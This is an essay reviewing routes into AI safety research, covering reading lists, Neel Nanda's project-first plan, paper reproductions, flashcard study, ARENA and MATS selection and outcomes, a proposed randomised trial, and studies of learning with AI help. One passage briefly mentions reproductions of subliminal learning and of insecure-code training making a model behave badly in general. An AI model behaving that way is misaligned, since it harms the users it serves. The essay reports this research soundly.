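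The writers were also unusually well prepared. Soares had been two years ahead of his classmates in mathematics, Turner was already a doctoral student, and Wentworth thinks he covered far more ground in college than the vast majority of people he knows. It was also possible to join MIRI without reading most of the books on its list. One of its researchers, who later summed up the reasoning behind the list, said he had read hardly any of them. Wentworth says that alignment researchers give very different advice on how to enter the field, and that their advice usually matches the path they took themselves.

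The route that Soares followed has also largely closed. In March 2019, MIRI added a note to its guide warning that the guide had changed little since 2015, and told programmers that they could apply for engineering jobs without knowing MIRI's research. By June 2022, MIRI was hiring fewer people, had stopped running its workshops for computer scientists, and referred readers to other guides. Someone who followed Soares's reading list today would be preparing for the open problems of 2013. His advice on how to study is less dated, although a learner who misses a disjunction can now show the page to an AI system instead of rereading the whole chapter.

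## Researchers who began with papers and small projects

Soares, Turner and Wentworth studied for months or years before they did much research. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, advises newcomers to start research after at most a month of study. He told 80,000 Hours that the field is about using a model's internals to understand it. In 2025 he published a full plan for getting into it, aimed at people who already know basic Python and the main ideas of machine learning.

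### A month of basics, then projects

| Stage | Time | What the learner does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | At most a month | Learns core mathematics, tools and techniques, mostly by writing code | After a month, ready or not |
| Short projects | Two to four weeks | Does throwaway projects of one to five days | Gradually, as the projects grow |
| Longer projects | Open-ended | Works in sprints of one or two weeks and writes up the good ones | After every sprint, unless the project is going very well |

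Nanda counts a month as about 200 working hours, so somebody with ten hours a week would need 20 weeks. That is more than the 120 hours of foundations in the invented comparison of the two orders of study. He caps preparation and expects the learner to fill the remaining gaps while doing research. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* is more cautious and suggests 700 to 1,400 hours, compared with roughly 300 for Nanda's first two stages. It recommends more reading early on and more building later, though its author had not yet become a research engineer.

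He counts a short list of things as essential. The learner should program a small *transformer*, the type of neural network behind today's language models, from scratch. They should also be able to use four techniques on a small model:

- linear probes
- *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes
- *sparse autoencoders*, which re-express activations as a few active features that people may find easier to interpret
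- searching a collection of texts for those that activate part of a model most strongly

Looking up the code is fine, as long as learners can correctly explain the core of each technique to a friend. Nanda advises them to skim most papers and read at least one very carefully. He often sees people with academic backgrounds read for months before they write any code. In an earlier guide, *Concrete steps to get started in transformer mechanistic interpretability*, he advised learners to spend at least a third of their time coding and playing with models.

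One of Nanda's starter projects, which would suit a newcomer well, is to reproduce a paper's probes for true and false sentences on a more recent model, then see how well they generalise and try to break them. He advises learners to change their approach if they have found out nothing in two hours, and says they can drop the problem after two or three dead ends. He also advises against getting attached to a first project, since a beginner probably chose it badly.

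After each project, the learner spends at least an hour reviewing what they tried, what worked, which mistakes they made and what they would do differently. Suppose the newcomer's probe gets every training sentence right but only 55% of new ones, and they spend a day adjusting the step size before they think to count the weights. In the review, they might make it a rule to check the score on new sentences first. Without the review, they could easily remember only that the probe worked in the end.

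Nanda last updated the plan on 2 September 2025. In December he added a note about his team's newer, more pragmatic approach. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes a move away from the ambition to reverse-engineer models and towards tasks on which researchers can test whether a method helps. This changes which long projects look worthwhile, but he left the plan's three stages as they were. His advice on studying with language models has probably gone out of date faster, as he expected.

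### Fast feedback first

The order of the stages follows from Nanda's view that people learn research by doing something and finding out how it went, so they improve fastest at skills with quick feedback. The last column of this table is only an illustration. It uses assumed feedback times of two hours, two days, two weeks and three months for someone working full-time.

| Feedback | Skills | Attempts in a year |
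|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging an experiment; interpreting one result | 1,000 |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results | 125 |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to give up on a direction | 25 |
| Months | Having good research ideas | 4 |

Nanda tells beginners to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor, rather than starting with an original idea. Coming up with research ideas is a skill they will get only four chances a year to improve.

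He also suggests ways to get quicker feedback on the slow skills. A learner can read a paper's introduction, stop, predict the methods and main results, and then check those predictions against the paper. Someone with a mentor can write down what they expect the mentor to say before each meeting. Both exercises are a kind of retrieval practice, with an expert's choice as the answer. But a learner who gets good at predicting published papers may only be learning what researchers already like to do.

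Nanda bases this advice on supervising many beginners, and gives no figures for how people fared on his plan or any other. He also says there isn't one correct way to learn research. His MATS applicants have an extra reason to follow his plan, because he asked them for about 12 hours of research on a problem of their choice, which is effectively a short project (*Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*).

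### The mathematics he keeps

Nanda had earlier written a guide to prerequisites with Jess Smith, and a comparison shows which mathematics survived.

| Subject | Nanda and Smith | Nanda's 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra | Bases, changing from one to another, and matrices as linear maps; eigenvalues and singular value decomposition as a bonus | Essential, now including singular value decomposition and the difference between low-rank and full-rank matrices |
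| Probability | Distributions, random variables, likelihood, the central limit theorem | The basics, mainly where they bear on transformers |
| Calculus | Gradients and the chain rule | Vector calculus, with the same limit |
| Other subjects | None | Some information theory and optimisation; the rest only for fun |

*Singular value decomposition* splits a matrix into simple pieces, ordered by how much each contributes, and the number of non-zero pieces is the matrix's rank. So Nanda now asks for a little more linear algebra than before and treats the other subjects more lightly. He has also made linear algebra easier to learn. Nanda and Smith offered a choice between a series of animated videos and *Linear Algebra Done Right*, the textbook that one newcomer found far too rigorous for this work, but the 2025 plan recommends only the videos.

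The list covers more than any one paper requires. Someone who worked backwards from the linear-probe paper alone would never learn singular value decomposition, and might not learn about rank either. Nanda worked backwards from the whole field's usual techniques. His approach is fairly close to that of Skycak, who wants people to learn the mathematics that tends to come up across their field, although Skycak would include a good deal more of it.

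### Six weeks of reimplementing algorithms

Daniel Ziegler followed a similar route in 2018. He had studied computer science at MIT and dropped out of a machine-learning PhD at Stanford. He was a strong programmer but knew only the basics of machine learning, and he wanted to be a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. According to 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), he asked the head of the team, Dario Amodei, for advice, then spent about six full-time weeks on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks.

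He and a housemate read 20 to 30 papers from a published list, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it. That took 40 to 60 hours, or at most a quarter of six ordinary working weeks. They spent most of the remaining time programming a handful of standard algorithms, which took two to ten days each. They tested each algorithm on a very easy task before trying a harder one, such as an Atari game.

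They stopped working on some algorithms once the code more or less worked, but they kept improving one until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's version. Adjusting settings wasn't enough, so they also had to reread their code, track extra measurements that might reveal a bug, and study OpenAI's code for small details, such as exactly how it rescaled the inputs. Papers often leave out such details, so a reader can understand an entire paper and still be unable to reproduce its result.

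Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, report that Daniel Ziegler sometimes programmed for 12 hours a day. He told them that he filled gaps in probability, statistics and linear algebra as he met them, which he found more efficient. OpenAI hired him, and he also had an offer from MIRI. Looking back, he wished he had spent a little more time on the concepts and mathematics of machine learning.

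This is a good result for six weeks, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The person running the team had told him what to practise, and the job used the same skills. He also had a study partner, which Soares had recommended but did not have himself. 80,000 Hours expected other people to need at least 200 hours of focused work on implementation and debugging, and probably more if they started with less experience.

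### Eight months on one paper

Matthew Rahtz chose a single paper and had a harder time. The paper described a way to train an agent from human judgements instead of a score written by a programmer. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent and pick the better one. A second neural network, the *reward predictor*, learns from these choices to predict which behaviour people prefer, and the agent learns to get high predicted rewards. OpenAI's researchers had taught a simulated leg to do a backflip with a few hundred comparisons.

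Rahtz (2018) gives an unusually detailed record of his project in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. He expected it to take three months of his spare time, which he thought was a pessimistic estimate, but it took eight. He used about 440 GPU hours and thousands of CPU hours, and paid around $850. Getting the first version to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing it.

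One bug set him back a couple of months. The program fed images into two training loops, and he had forgotten to rescale them in the second. The reward predictor's accuracy looked fine, so it didn't reveal the mistake. He found the bug by asking why the agent learned much better from the difference between successive images than from the images themselves. Subtracting one image from the next removed the background, which suggested that something was wrong with the scaling.

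Slow and unreliable feedback made this worse. A run could take ten hours, so he used up a week testing each idea as it occurred to him, without solving anything. He made better progress once he kept a detailed log and thought for up to an hour before each run. Near the end, he discovered that settings he had trusted worked only one time in three. At that rate, correct code will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, and a single success is weak evidence too.

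Rahtz had hoped to become a better researcher. He didn't think he had, though he became a much better machine-learning engineer. Implementing a paper had taught him little about finding ideas that are both interesting and manageable. He thought it might have been better to write critical summaries of influential papers, or to extend a paper that came with clean code. This fits the research on transfer, since he had practised debugging for eight months but had hardly practised choosing questions.

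Ziegler's later advice would have reduced the risk. According to *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), Ziegler suggested reproducing one paper in full and roughly reimplementing a few others without trying to match their performance.

### Reproducing papers in 2025

Recent reproductions can be far quicker. In 2025 one experienced researcher reproduced parts of a paper on *subliminal learning* in three hours, on the day it came out. In subliminal learning, a language model picks up another model's traits from apparently unrelated data. The same researcher had reproduced an earlier finding that training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in general. They then removed one kind of insecure example from the data and found that the bad behaviour still appeared.

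It's unfair to judge methods of study by comparing three hours with eight months. The later papers involved further training of existing language models, while Rahtz had to build a complicated system around an unstable algorithm, without today's coding assistants, and was learning the field as he went. *On ML Experiments* puts the traditional time for reproducing results at days to weeks per paper, depending partly on the researcher's expertise. But the variation on the insecure-code experiment shows that going from copying to research can be a small step when each run takes few resources.

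*My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) is a newcomer's less triumphant account of a sabbatical spent learning AI safety, partly through independent projects in different areas. Several projects produced something useful, including work on a toy model and on sparse autoencoders. Others "failed fast", and the author published what there was to say about them and moved on. Nanda expects short projects to go roughly this way, but few people write about the failures.

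Stopping a project can be hard. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes a risky project that took its author 453 hours over 10 to 12 months in 2023. The project led to a paper at a NeurIPS workshop, but the author thinks the team should have published what it had when the training camp that hosted the project ended, because the extra months didn't improve the results. Under Nanda's rule, the team would have had to show every week or two that the project was worth continuing.

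### Reading AlphaGo with flashcards

Michael Nielsen, who wrote Quantum Country with Matuschak, combined backchaining with spaced repetition. In *Augmenting Long-term Memory* (2018), he describes preparing a magazine article about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He had written a book on neural networks but knew nothing about Go or much of the reinforcement learning behind the system.

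He began by skimming the AlphaGo paper five or six times. On each pass he made Anki cards for whatever he could easily understand and ignored the rest. The first cards covered basic facts, such as the size of a Go board and where AlphaGo got its training data. As more of the paper became easy to understand, he made cards about the structure of the networks. He then read the paper thoroughly twice. After a few days' work spread over several weeks, he had several hundred cards, some of them close to research questions.

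The usual backchaining procedure is to trace each difficult term to its prerequisites. Nielsen instead kept learning easy facts until the difficult passages contained fewer items that were new to him, as cognitive load theory would recommend. This method works best when a paper has plenty of easy facts. Soares could have made cards for the definitions on his first pass through a chapter of *Model Theory*, but he would still have needed to work out what the theorems were for.

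About a year later, DeepMind published papers on two successors to AlphaGo. Nielsen had hardly thought about the subject in between, but says he got a pretty good understanding of the papers in less than an hour. He credits the cards, and thinks he would have retained less from ordinary notes. He didn't test ordinary notes, though, and he judged his own understanding. The new systems also shared many ideas with the old one, so he was applying what he knew to similar material.

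Nielsen spent a few days making the cards, and he estimates that an average card takes another four to seven minutes of review over 20 years. Three hundred cards would therefore take 20 to 35 hours to review, which is reasonable for someone who keeps returning to the subject but a lot for one magazine article. He also found that Anki works much better when he uses it for a creative project than when he stockpiles knowledge for later. He admits that he was still far from an expert and would have needed far more work to build such a system. Ziegler's six weeks of programming taught him a rather different skill in the same field, which was turning the mathematics in a paper into running code.

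### Gaps, misused methods and narrow knowledge

People who start with projects may have gaps they can't see. Nanda's fixed list covers some of these, because a learner who has studied rank has a good chance of recognising the problem with the oversized probe. A quick experiment can reveal others. A newcomer who trains the probe on random answers will see that a perfect training score means little, even if they have never heard of rank.

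They still have to think of the experiment, though. Nanda suggests spending five minutes listing ways in which a result could be false, but a beginner's list will leave out problems the beginner doesn't know about. A mentor can add to the list, and Nanda considers finding one a major priority. He also thinks it's fine to stop for half a day to learn some background, which is enough time to read about the rank of a matrix but probably not to learn linear algebra.

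Beginners may also use a method without understanding its limits. Nanda gives an example from work on *unlearning*, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The inventors of one method thought it worked by adding a meaningful vector to the activations. Later researchers found that a random vector did just as well, because any sufficiently large vector disrupted the model. The inventors weren't beginners, and testing a random vector would have helped them where more textbooks might not have. Nanda is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is "substantially false".

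This makes routine comparisons with simple alternatives a better defence than preparation alone. Foundations still help, because someone who understands a method can think of more ways it could produce misleading results. Nanda accepts part of the objection and tells beginners to avoid highly technical papers for their first projects. He also warns that they often become confident in their ideas well before they learn to doubt the bad ones. Nobody has measured whether people who start from projects make more of these mistakes than people who start from textbooks.

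Knowledge gained from a project can also be too specific to it. Ziegler's preparation suited OpenAI partly because the company focused on reinforcement learning. Nanda lists several lines of interpretability research that became popular and then faded, including his own studies of small models that had learned simple mathematical tasks. Someone who had learned only the techniques used in that work would have had to learn new ones, though the linear algebra would have stayed useful.

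Doing several projects partly solves the problem. In two to four weeks, a learner can do anything from two five-day projects to twenty one-day ones, using a different method in each. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, people applied a principle more often after comparing two examples of it. Nanda's review covers one project at a time, so a learner could improve it by also asking what the latest project had in common with the previous one.

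Reproducing a paper can help someone understand a method's limits, because they find out how easily the result breaks. In the forum discussion *Where are the AI safety replications*, one researcher describes a paper that repeated earlier interpretability work and found flaws in it.

### Why the route suits experiments better than theory

Starting projects early makes sense if a learner can quickly find out what went wrong. When Nanda explores a small model, he aims for a new graph every few minutes. A beginner can train a probe without fully understanding it, check its score on new sentences, change something and try again the same morning. Deep reinforcement learning was also experimental, but a ten-hour run that fails two times in three gives a learner much less information, which is why the same general advice worked out so differently for Rahtz.

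Theory has fewer such signals. No error message appears when a definition fails to capture the idea behind it, and gaps in a proof are easy to miss. Someone who only half understands a theorem may have nothing to try next, whereas with code they could often investigate a number it produced. Catherine Olsson, a research engineer who appeared alongside Ziegler, told Wiblin and Harris that proving theorems in decision theory is "categorically a completely different type of work" from deep reinforcement learning.

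Prerequisites are also harder to postpone when the work involves proofs. A newcomer can use PyTorch to calculate gradients before learning how the calculation works, because the software does it correctly. Someone reading a proof can take an earlier theorem on trust, but to change the proof they usually need to know why each condition is there.

Theorists can still use part of this method. Someone trying to define what makes an AI system conservative can test a definition on a world with two states and three actions, and may find within hours that it also counts a reckless system as conservative. If the definition passes, they will still need other people, and perhaps several months, to find out whether it leads to worthwhile theorems.

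## Interviews, surveys and records of training programmes

Soares, Turner, Ziegler and the others each describe a single route into research. Interviews and records of training programmes cover more people in less detail, and nearly all of them had already got a job or a place on a competitive programme.

### Eleven interviews

*How to become an AI safety researcher* is based on interviews with eleven people, including Turner and Wentworth, from a variety of organisations and subfields. They weren't a random sample, and one asked not to be counted as a safety researcher. All eleven had studied a scientific or technical subject, usually computer science or mathematics. Three had dropped out of a PhD, and almost all the other eight had finished one or were still working on one.

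One reader doubted that this was typical, and found that only one of eight researchers at Redwood Research had started a PhD, compared with five of eleven at MIRI. An Anthropic employee replied that 12 of 24 technical staff there had PhDs, nine of them in physics and none in machine learning. These counts are several years old, but they include people who entered the field with a doctorate in another subject or without one.

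The interviewer thinks researchers should have taken at least one machine-learning course, besides the usual linear algebra, probability and calculus. Theorists need broader mathematics, because an unexpected fact may help with a proof. But the interviewer warns that demanding mathematics can feel like progress when it isn't.

Many of the eleven recommended reading at least one paper a day. At Ziegler's pace of two hours a paper, someone who studies ten hours a week would spend all of that time reading five papers. The interviewer suggests organised notes or Anki for material worth remembering, but thinks Anki may not help much with getting a feel for a field.

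The interviewer also thinks that studying mathematics teaches people to turn intuitions into precise statements. A reader disagreed, because mathematics students usually receive the definitions and only derive conclusions from them. Finding a definition that captures some part of the world may be a different skill. If so, someone could finish many textbooks without practising it. Kwa had the same worry about long preparation.

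### Where theorists agree and disagree

In private conversations, more than 20 safety researchers gave advice on moving into theoretical work. Almost all of them thought people could learn basic machine learning as they went along but needed to set time aside for mathematics. In their experience, people without a mathematical background often struggle with linear algebra, while mathematicians rarely have trouble with machine learning. So a newcomer might study linear algebra systematically and learn the rest as their research requires it.

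They also thought that theorists did not need the most advanced graduate mathematics. Garrabrant's work at MIRI, for example, used logic at roughly the level of a recent mathematics graduate. They worried more about research skills, because most of these are very hard to learn without a mentor.

They disagreed about how much of other people's thinking to absorb first. Some thought newcomers should adopt a senior researcher's whole view of the problem and question it later. Others, especially those pessimistic about current work, wanted newcomers to approach the central problems with fresh eyes, hoping that one of them would find something new. They also disagreed about when to start independent research. Some encouraged it straight after a first degree, while others thought that independent researchers do well mainly because most of them have already done research at a university.

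Nobody published a count of how many held each view. The conversations are good evidence that experienced people disagree, but they can't show who is right.

### How ARENA teaches

ARENA's course in May and June 2026 began with an optional week on neural networks. Participants then spent a week each on transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluating language models, followed by a week on a project. On most days early in the course, they did a short reading and then worked through structured exercises in pairs. For the project week of the October course, ARENA encouraged participants to reproduce a paper.

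*How ARENA course material gets made* explains how one course writer produces the exercises. The writer reproduces a paper's main results, divides the code into short functions, and turns some of those functions into exercises that each test one idea. The exercises usually include hints where the writer got stuck. Learners can check their work against full solutions. *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, comes as two notebooks, one with the exercises and one with the answers and expected output.

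One set in *New ARENA material* (2026) guides learners through reproducing a paper that trains linear probes on true and false statements, which is almost exactly what the newcomer needs. The set takes a day or two, and the only recommended prerequisite within the course is building a transformer. Other sets include experiments that fail, and ask the learner to work out why, practice that backchaining alone seldom provides.

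The same announcement recommends completing only the exercises that seem worthwhile. This is exercise sampling, except that the learner chooses the exercises instead of drawing them at random.

Pair programming divided participants more than anything else in the course. Many called it the most valuable part. It also gives each person somebody close by who might notice a misread line, which Soares didn't have. ARENA collects feedback every day and uses it to pair people who work well together.

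### Confidence before and after

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills out of ten at the beginning and end of each course. The table gives average ratings for its two courses in the first half of 2026, with 29 and 26 participants. The last column shows how long the second group thought it would have taken them to learn each week's material alone.

| Topic | January–February | May–June | Estimated time alone |
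|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 6.2 to 8.7 | 5.7 to 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.3 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluating language models | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

These are large gains in confidence, but ARENA reports no test of skill at the end of either course. Several participants in the second group said that they or others had got only about halfway through the interpretability material, yet the group's confidence in identifying *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, rose from 4.3 to 7.9.

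The starting ratings are uncertain too. When ARENA asked the first group to look back at them, roughly equal numbers thought their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. Someone who discovers in week two how much there is to know about reinforcement learning may expect a 6 to require far more knowledge at the end of the programme than they did at the start.

The second group's estimates add up to 9.6 weeks of studying alone, compared with four weeks of teaching. But nobody in the group had tried both, and one participant said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. A person studying alone could get some of that structure and motivation from a timetable and a partner.

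Job outcomes can easily make the effects of selection look like the effects of teaching. Six of ARENA's 26 participants finished the course with full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, and being at ARENA had led to two of those applications. The course had also attracted 571 applications for about 30 places, and applicants had to pass a coding test and an interview.

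### What MATS selects for

Unsigned analyses of MATS applications, dated May 2026 and hosted outside MATS's website, describe a similar competition. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 fellowship. Language models screened the applications and graded those that passed. In the empirical track, the top 600 or so applicants then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers across all tracks.

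The empirical track's formula was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Mathematics made up a fifth of the technical execution score and only 7% of an applicant's total score, compared with 17.5% for machine-learning engineering and 10.5% for software engineering. Ten more points for research skills raised the total by up to five points, while ten more for mathematics raised it by 0.7. MATS also reduced the research score by as much as 40% if the applicant's experience was far from the mentor's topic.

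A relevant project therefore helps an applicant much more than another mathematics course. Mathematics may matter more in the work itself than the formula suggests, since an applicant may have needed it to do the research that earned a high score.

Fellows then do research with the mentor who chose them. MATS now has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, compared with 20 for 63 in winter 2023–24. MATS expects a typical fellow in a theoretical stream at the Alignment Research Center to spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

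Mentors later rate fellows on their research, their skill in the field, their knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to its aims. According to *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, part of the same unsigned set, a coding test predicted fairly well who would get through selection. When an applicant who got through was compared with one who didn't, the successful applicant had the higher test score 70–78% of the time. But among those who became fellows, test scores barely correlated with mentors' ratings in any of three cohorts.

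Coding may still matter. Suppose a programme admits people whose coding and research scores add up to at least 140. Someone who scores 60 for coding needs at least 80 for research, while someone who scores 90 for coding needs only 50. Among those admitted, the weaker coders will tend to be the better researchers, which can hide a real benefit from coding. All the information in the applications together explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts, so a rejection is fairly weak evidence of how well a person would have done.

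### Where MATS alumni go

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), written for MATS, reports that 78% of the 72 alumni who answered a survey were working on alignment, including those doing independent research. But only 46% of alumni from the first four programmes answered, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

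Only one of the 72 alumni reported working on AI capabilities (making systems more powerful), but MATS later disclosed that two more had given that answer after the cut-off for the statistics.

The unsigned analyses include a newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents and no stated response rate. When MATS asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The commentary concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, but this is true only if the last three are combined. It also puts the share working at AI safety organisations at 50–80% or more, although the table above it shows at least 83% for every cohort. The survey is better evidence that alumni valued several kinds of help than of where they all work.

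Other programmes' outcomes need the same caution. Anthropic offered full-time jobs to more than 40% of its past fellows, but that figure doesn't show how much they learned in the programme, because Anthropic had chosen them and then watched them work for months.

### Which skills employers find lacking

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they need and can't find. It concluded that AI automation is raising the standard employers expect of people. Its six recommendations include having mentors carry out standardised evaluations and giving trainees access to production codebases, the large bodies of code that organisations run. Learners who work alone through textbooks or small notebooks get little practice with such code.

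Earlier surveys asked fellows themselves what obstacles they faced. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% told MATS that their publication record was still an obstacle. Lack of mentorship and collaborators had become less of a problem during the programme. Fellows rated the improvement in their technical skills at 7.2 out of 10, but MATS had asked them to compare it with the summer they imagined they would otherwise have had.

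Some employers have named a task that a candidate should be able to do. 80,000 Hours quotes Google DeepMind's safety team as saying it would probably interview an engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted someone who could add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks. These tests date from about 2022 and 2023, and coding agents have since made both much easier to pass. Neither company asked how the person had learned to do the work.

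### The people missing from the records

ARENA surveyed people who finished its course, and MATS surveyed people it had admitted. Both programmes reject about 95% of applicants, and many more people presumably study alone without applying. The surveys therefore exclude people who spent a year on linear algebra and then took another job, and people who started with papers, found them incomprehensible and gave up.

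Leaving these people out makes the route that discourages more of them look better than it is, and we can't tell from the records which route that is. A software executive who read the eleven interviews made the related point that he had done a lot of embedded programming before reaching his position but wouldn't recommend it to anyone else.

### A trial that a programme could run

A training programme could avoid much of this by assigning people to a study method at random. MATS turned away at least 480 people in 2026 who had reached the last stage of its empirical track. It could offer them 120 hours of guided preparation for the next round:

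1. Everyone takes a test of programming, mathematics and machine learning.
2. Half of them, chosen at random, spend 80 hours on linear algebra, probability and calculus, then 40 on exercises based on papers. The other half start with those exercises and study mathematics only when an exercise requires it.
3. Within each half, a random half spend ten of their hours reviewing flashcards, while the others do more exercises.
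4. Everyone takes new tests at the end and again six months later, including those who dropped out. The markers don't know who studied in which way.

In the tests, participants should have a day to reproduce a small, unfamiliar result. They should also be shown a suspiciously perfect training score, with no hint that anything is wrong. Another task could be to read a chapter on mathematics that is new to them and then be tested on it, since advocates of foundations expect that knowing the foundations makes later learning faster.

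The first test reduces the number of people needed, because the researchers can adjust for what people already knew. If early and late scores correlate at 0.53, as in Simonsmeier and colleagues' meta-analysis, about 126 people in each half would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, instead of the 175 needed without that adjustment. If 30% never take the last test, the trial would need to start with 360 people. Three-quarters of the applicants MATS turned away at the last stage would have to agree to take part, so the trial would probably have to recruit from ARENA's applicants as well. Testing flashcards too doesn't require more people, because every participant counts in both comparisons.

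Dropouts would be the main difficulty. If more people leave one group, those who remain may be its most determined members, so it would be worth paying everyone, including those who drop out, to take the final test. The dropout rate would itself be useful to people who plan to study alone.

Getting a research job would be a poor main outcome for the trial. If 10% of one group and 15% of the other eventually got one, the trial would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

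## Experiments on studying with AI help

Anyone running such a trial would also have to decide whether participants could use AI. An AI model can do the recalling and problem solving that the learner would otherwise have learned from. It can also provide explanations and corrections that people studying alone usually lack. A newcomer who asks a model for the derivative of the log loss gets it in seconds but doesn't practice deriving it. If they derive it first and then ask the model to find any mistakes, they get the practice and don't spend an evening looking for a wrong sign.

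*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes what people produce with AI from what they can do afterwards without it. Only a test without AI shows whether they learned anything. Good results during practice can mislead people even when they don't use AI, as happened to the students in Roediger and Karpicke's study who only reread.

### An open chatbot and a tutor that gave hints

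*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about studying with AI help. It reports a randomised trial at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, the trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. A third used a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to give hints designed by teachers instead of solutions.

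| Group | Practice problems, compared with textbooks and notes | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% better | No detectable difference |

Bastani and colleagues wrote that students used the open chatbot as a "crutch". The hints largely prevented the harm, but students who got them did no better in the exam than those with textbooks, although their practice scores had more than doubled. A learner judging by practice scores would have thought both versions had worked very well.

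### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment closer to what a newcomer to alignment does. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half could ask GPT-4o for help, which could include writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

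Anthropic reports that the AI group in its trial averaged 50% on the quiz, while the group without AI averaged 67%. The effect size was 0.74, but with 26 people in each group the confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3. AI didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. It did help people finish, since four of those without it ran out of time on the second task. The largest gap was on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors and fixed them alone, which is probably how they learned to debug.

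Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used it.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
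| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to debug or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, while the other twelve averaged 33%. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the four who kept asking for debugging help may have done so because they were already lost.

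An older experiment had a milder result. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had used Codex, an early code generator, did about as well as others on tests without it, including one a week later. But they had also modified code by hand during the experiment, so they got some of the practice missed by the people who delegated most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

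### Trials in which AI helped

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with a Harvard physics class that already used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of just listening. The 194 students tried both methods. They learned more from the tutor, and in less time, according to the summary in *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026). The model was much weaker than current ones, since the results appeared in May 2024. But the researchers had designed the tutor around the same teaching principles as the class, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot would do as well. They recommend the tutor mainly for introducing new material, leaving class time for harder skills, according to Harvard University (2024).

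An ordinary chatbot can help too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI, mainly GPT-4o, scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others on a test taken without AI. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, since it falls to 0.15 standard deviations when students who admitted breaking the rules are excluded. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

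Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a modest gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The average combines very different tools and comparisons.

For newer models, the largest direct test is *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2026, 2,383 students prepared for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, with one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI tutors ranged from small open models to GPT-5.5 Pro. After an hour, students with AI tutors had gained about six percentage points more than those without a tutor, and about as much as those with a human expert. One model produced this gain for about seven cents a session. But students without a tutor spent the hour watching unrelated videos, so the trial doesn't show whether AI is better than an hour with a good textbook.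 Researchers at a company, Handshake AI, ran the trial and tested students immediately after the session.

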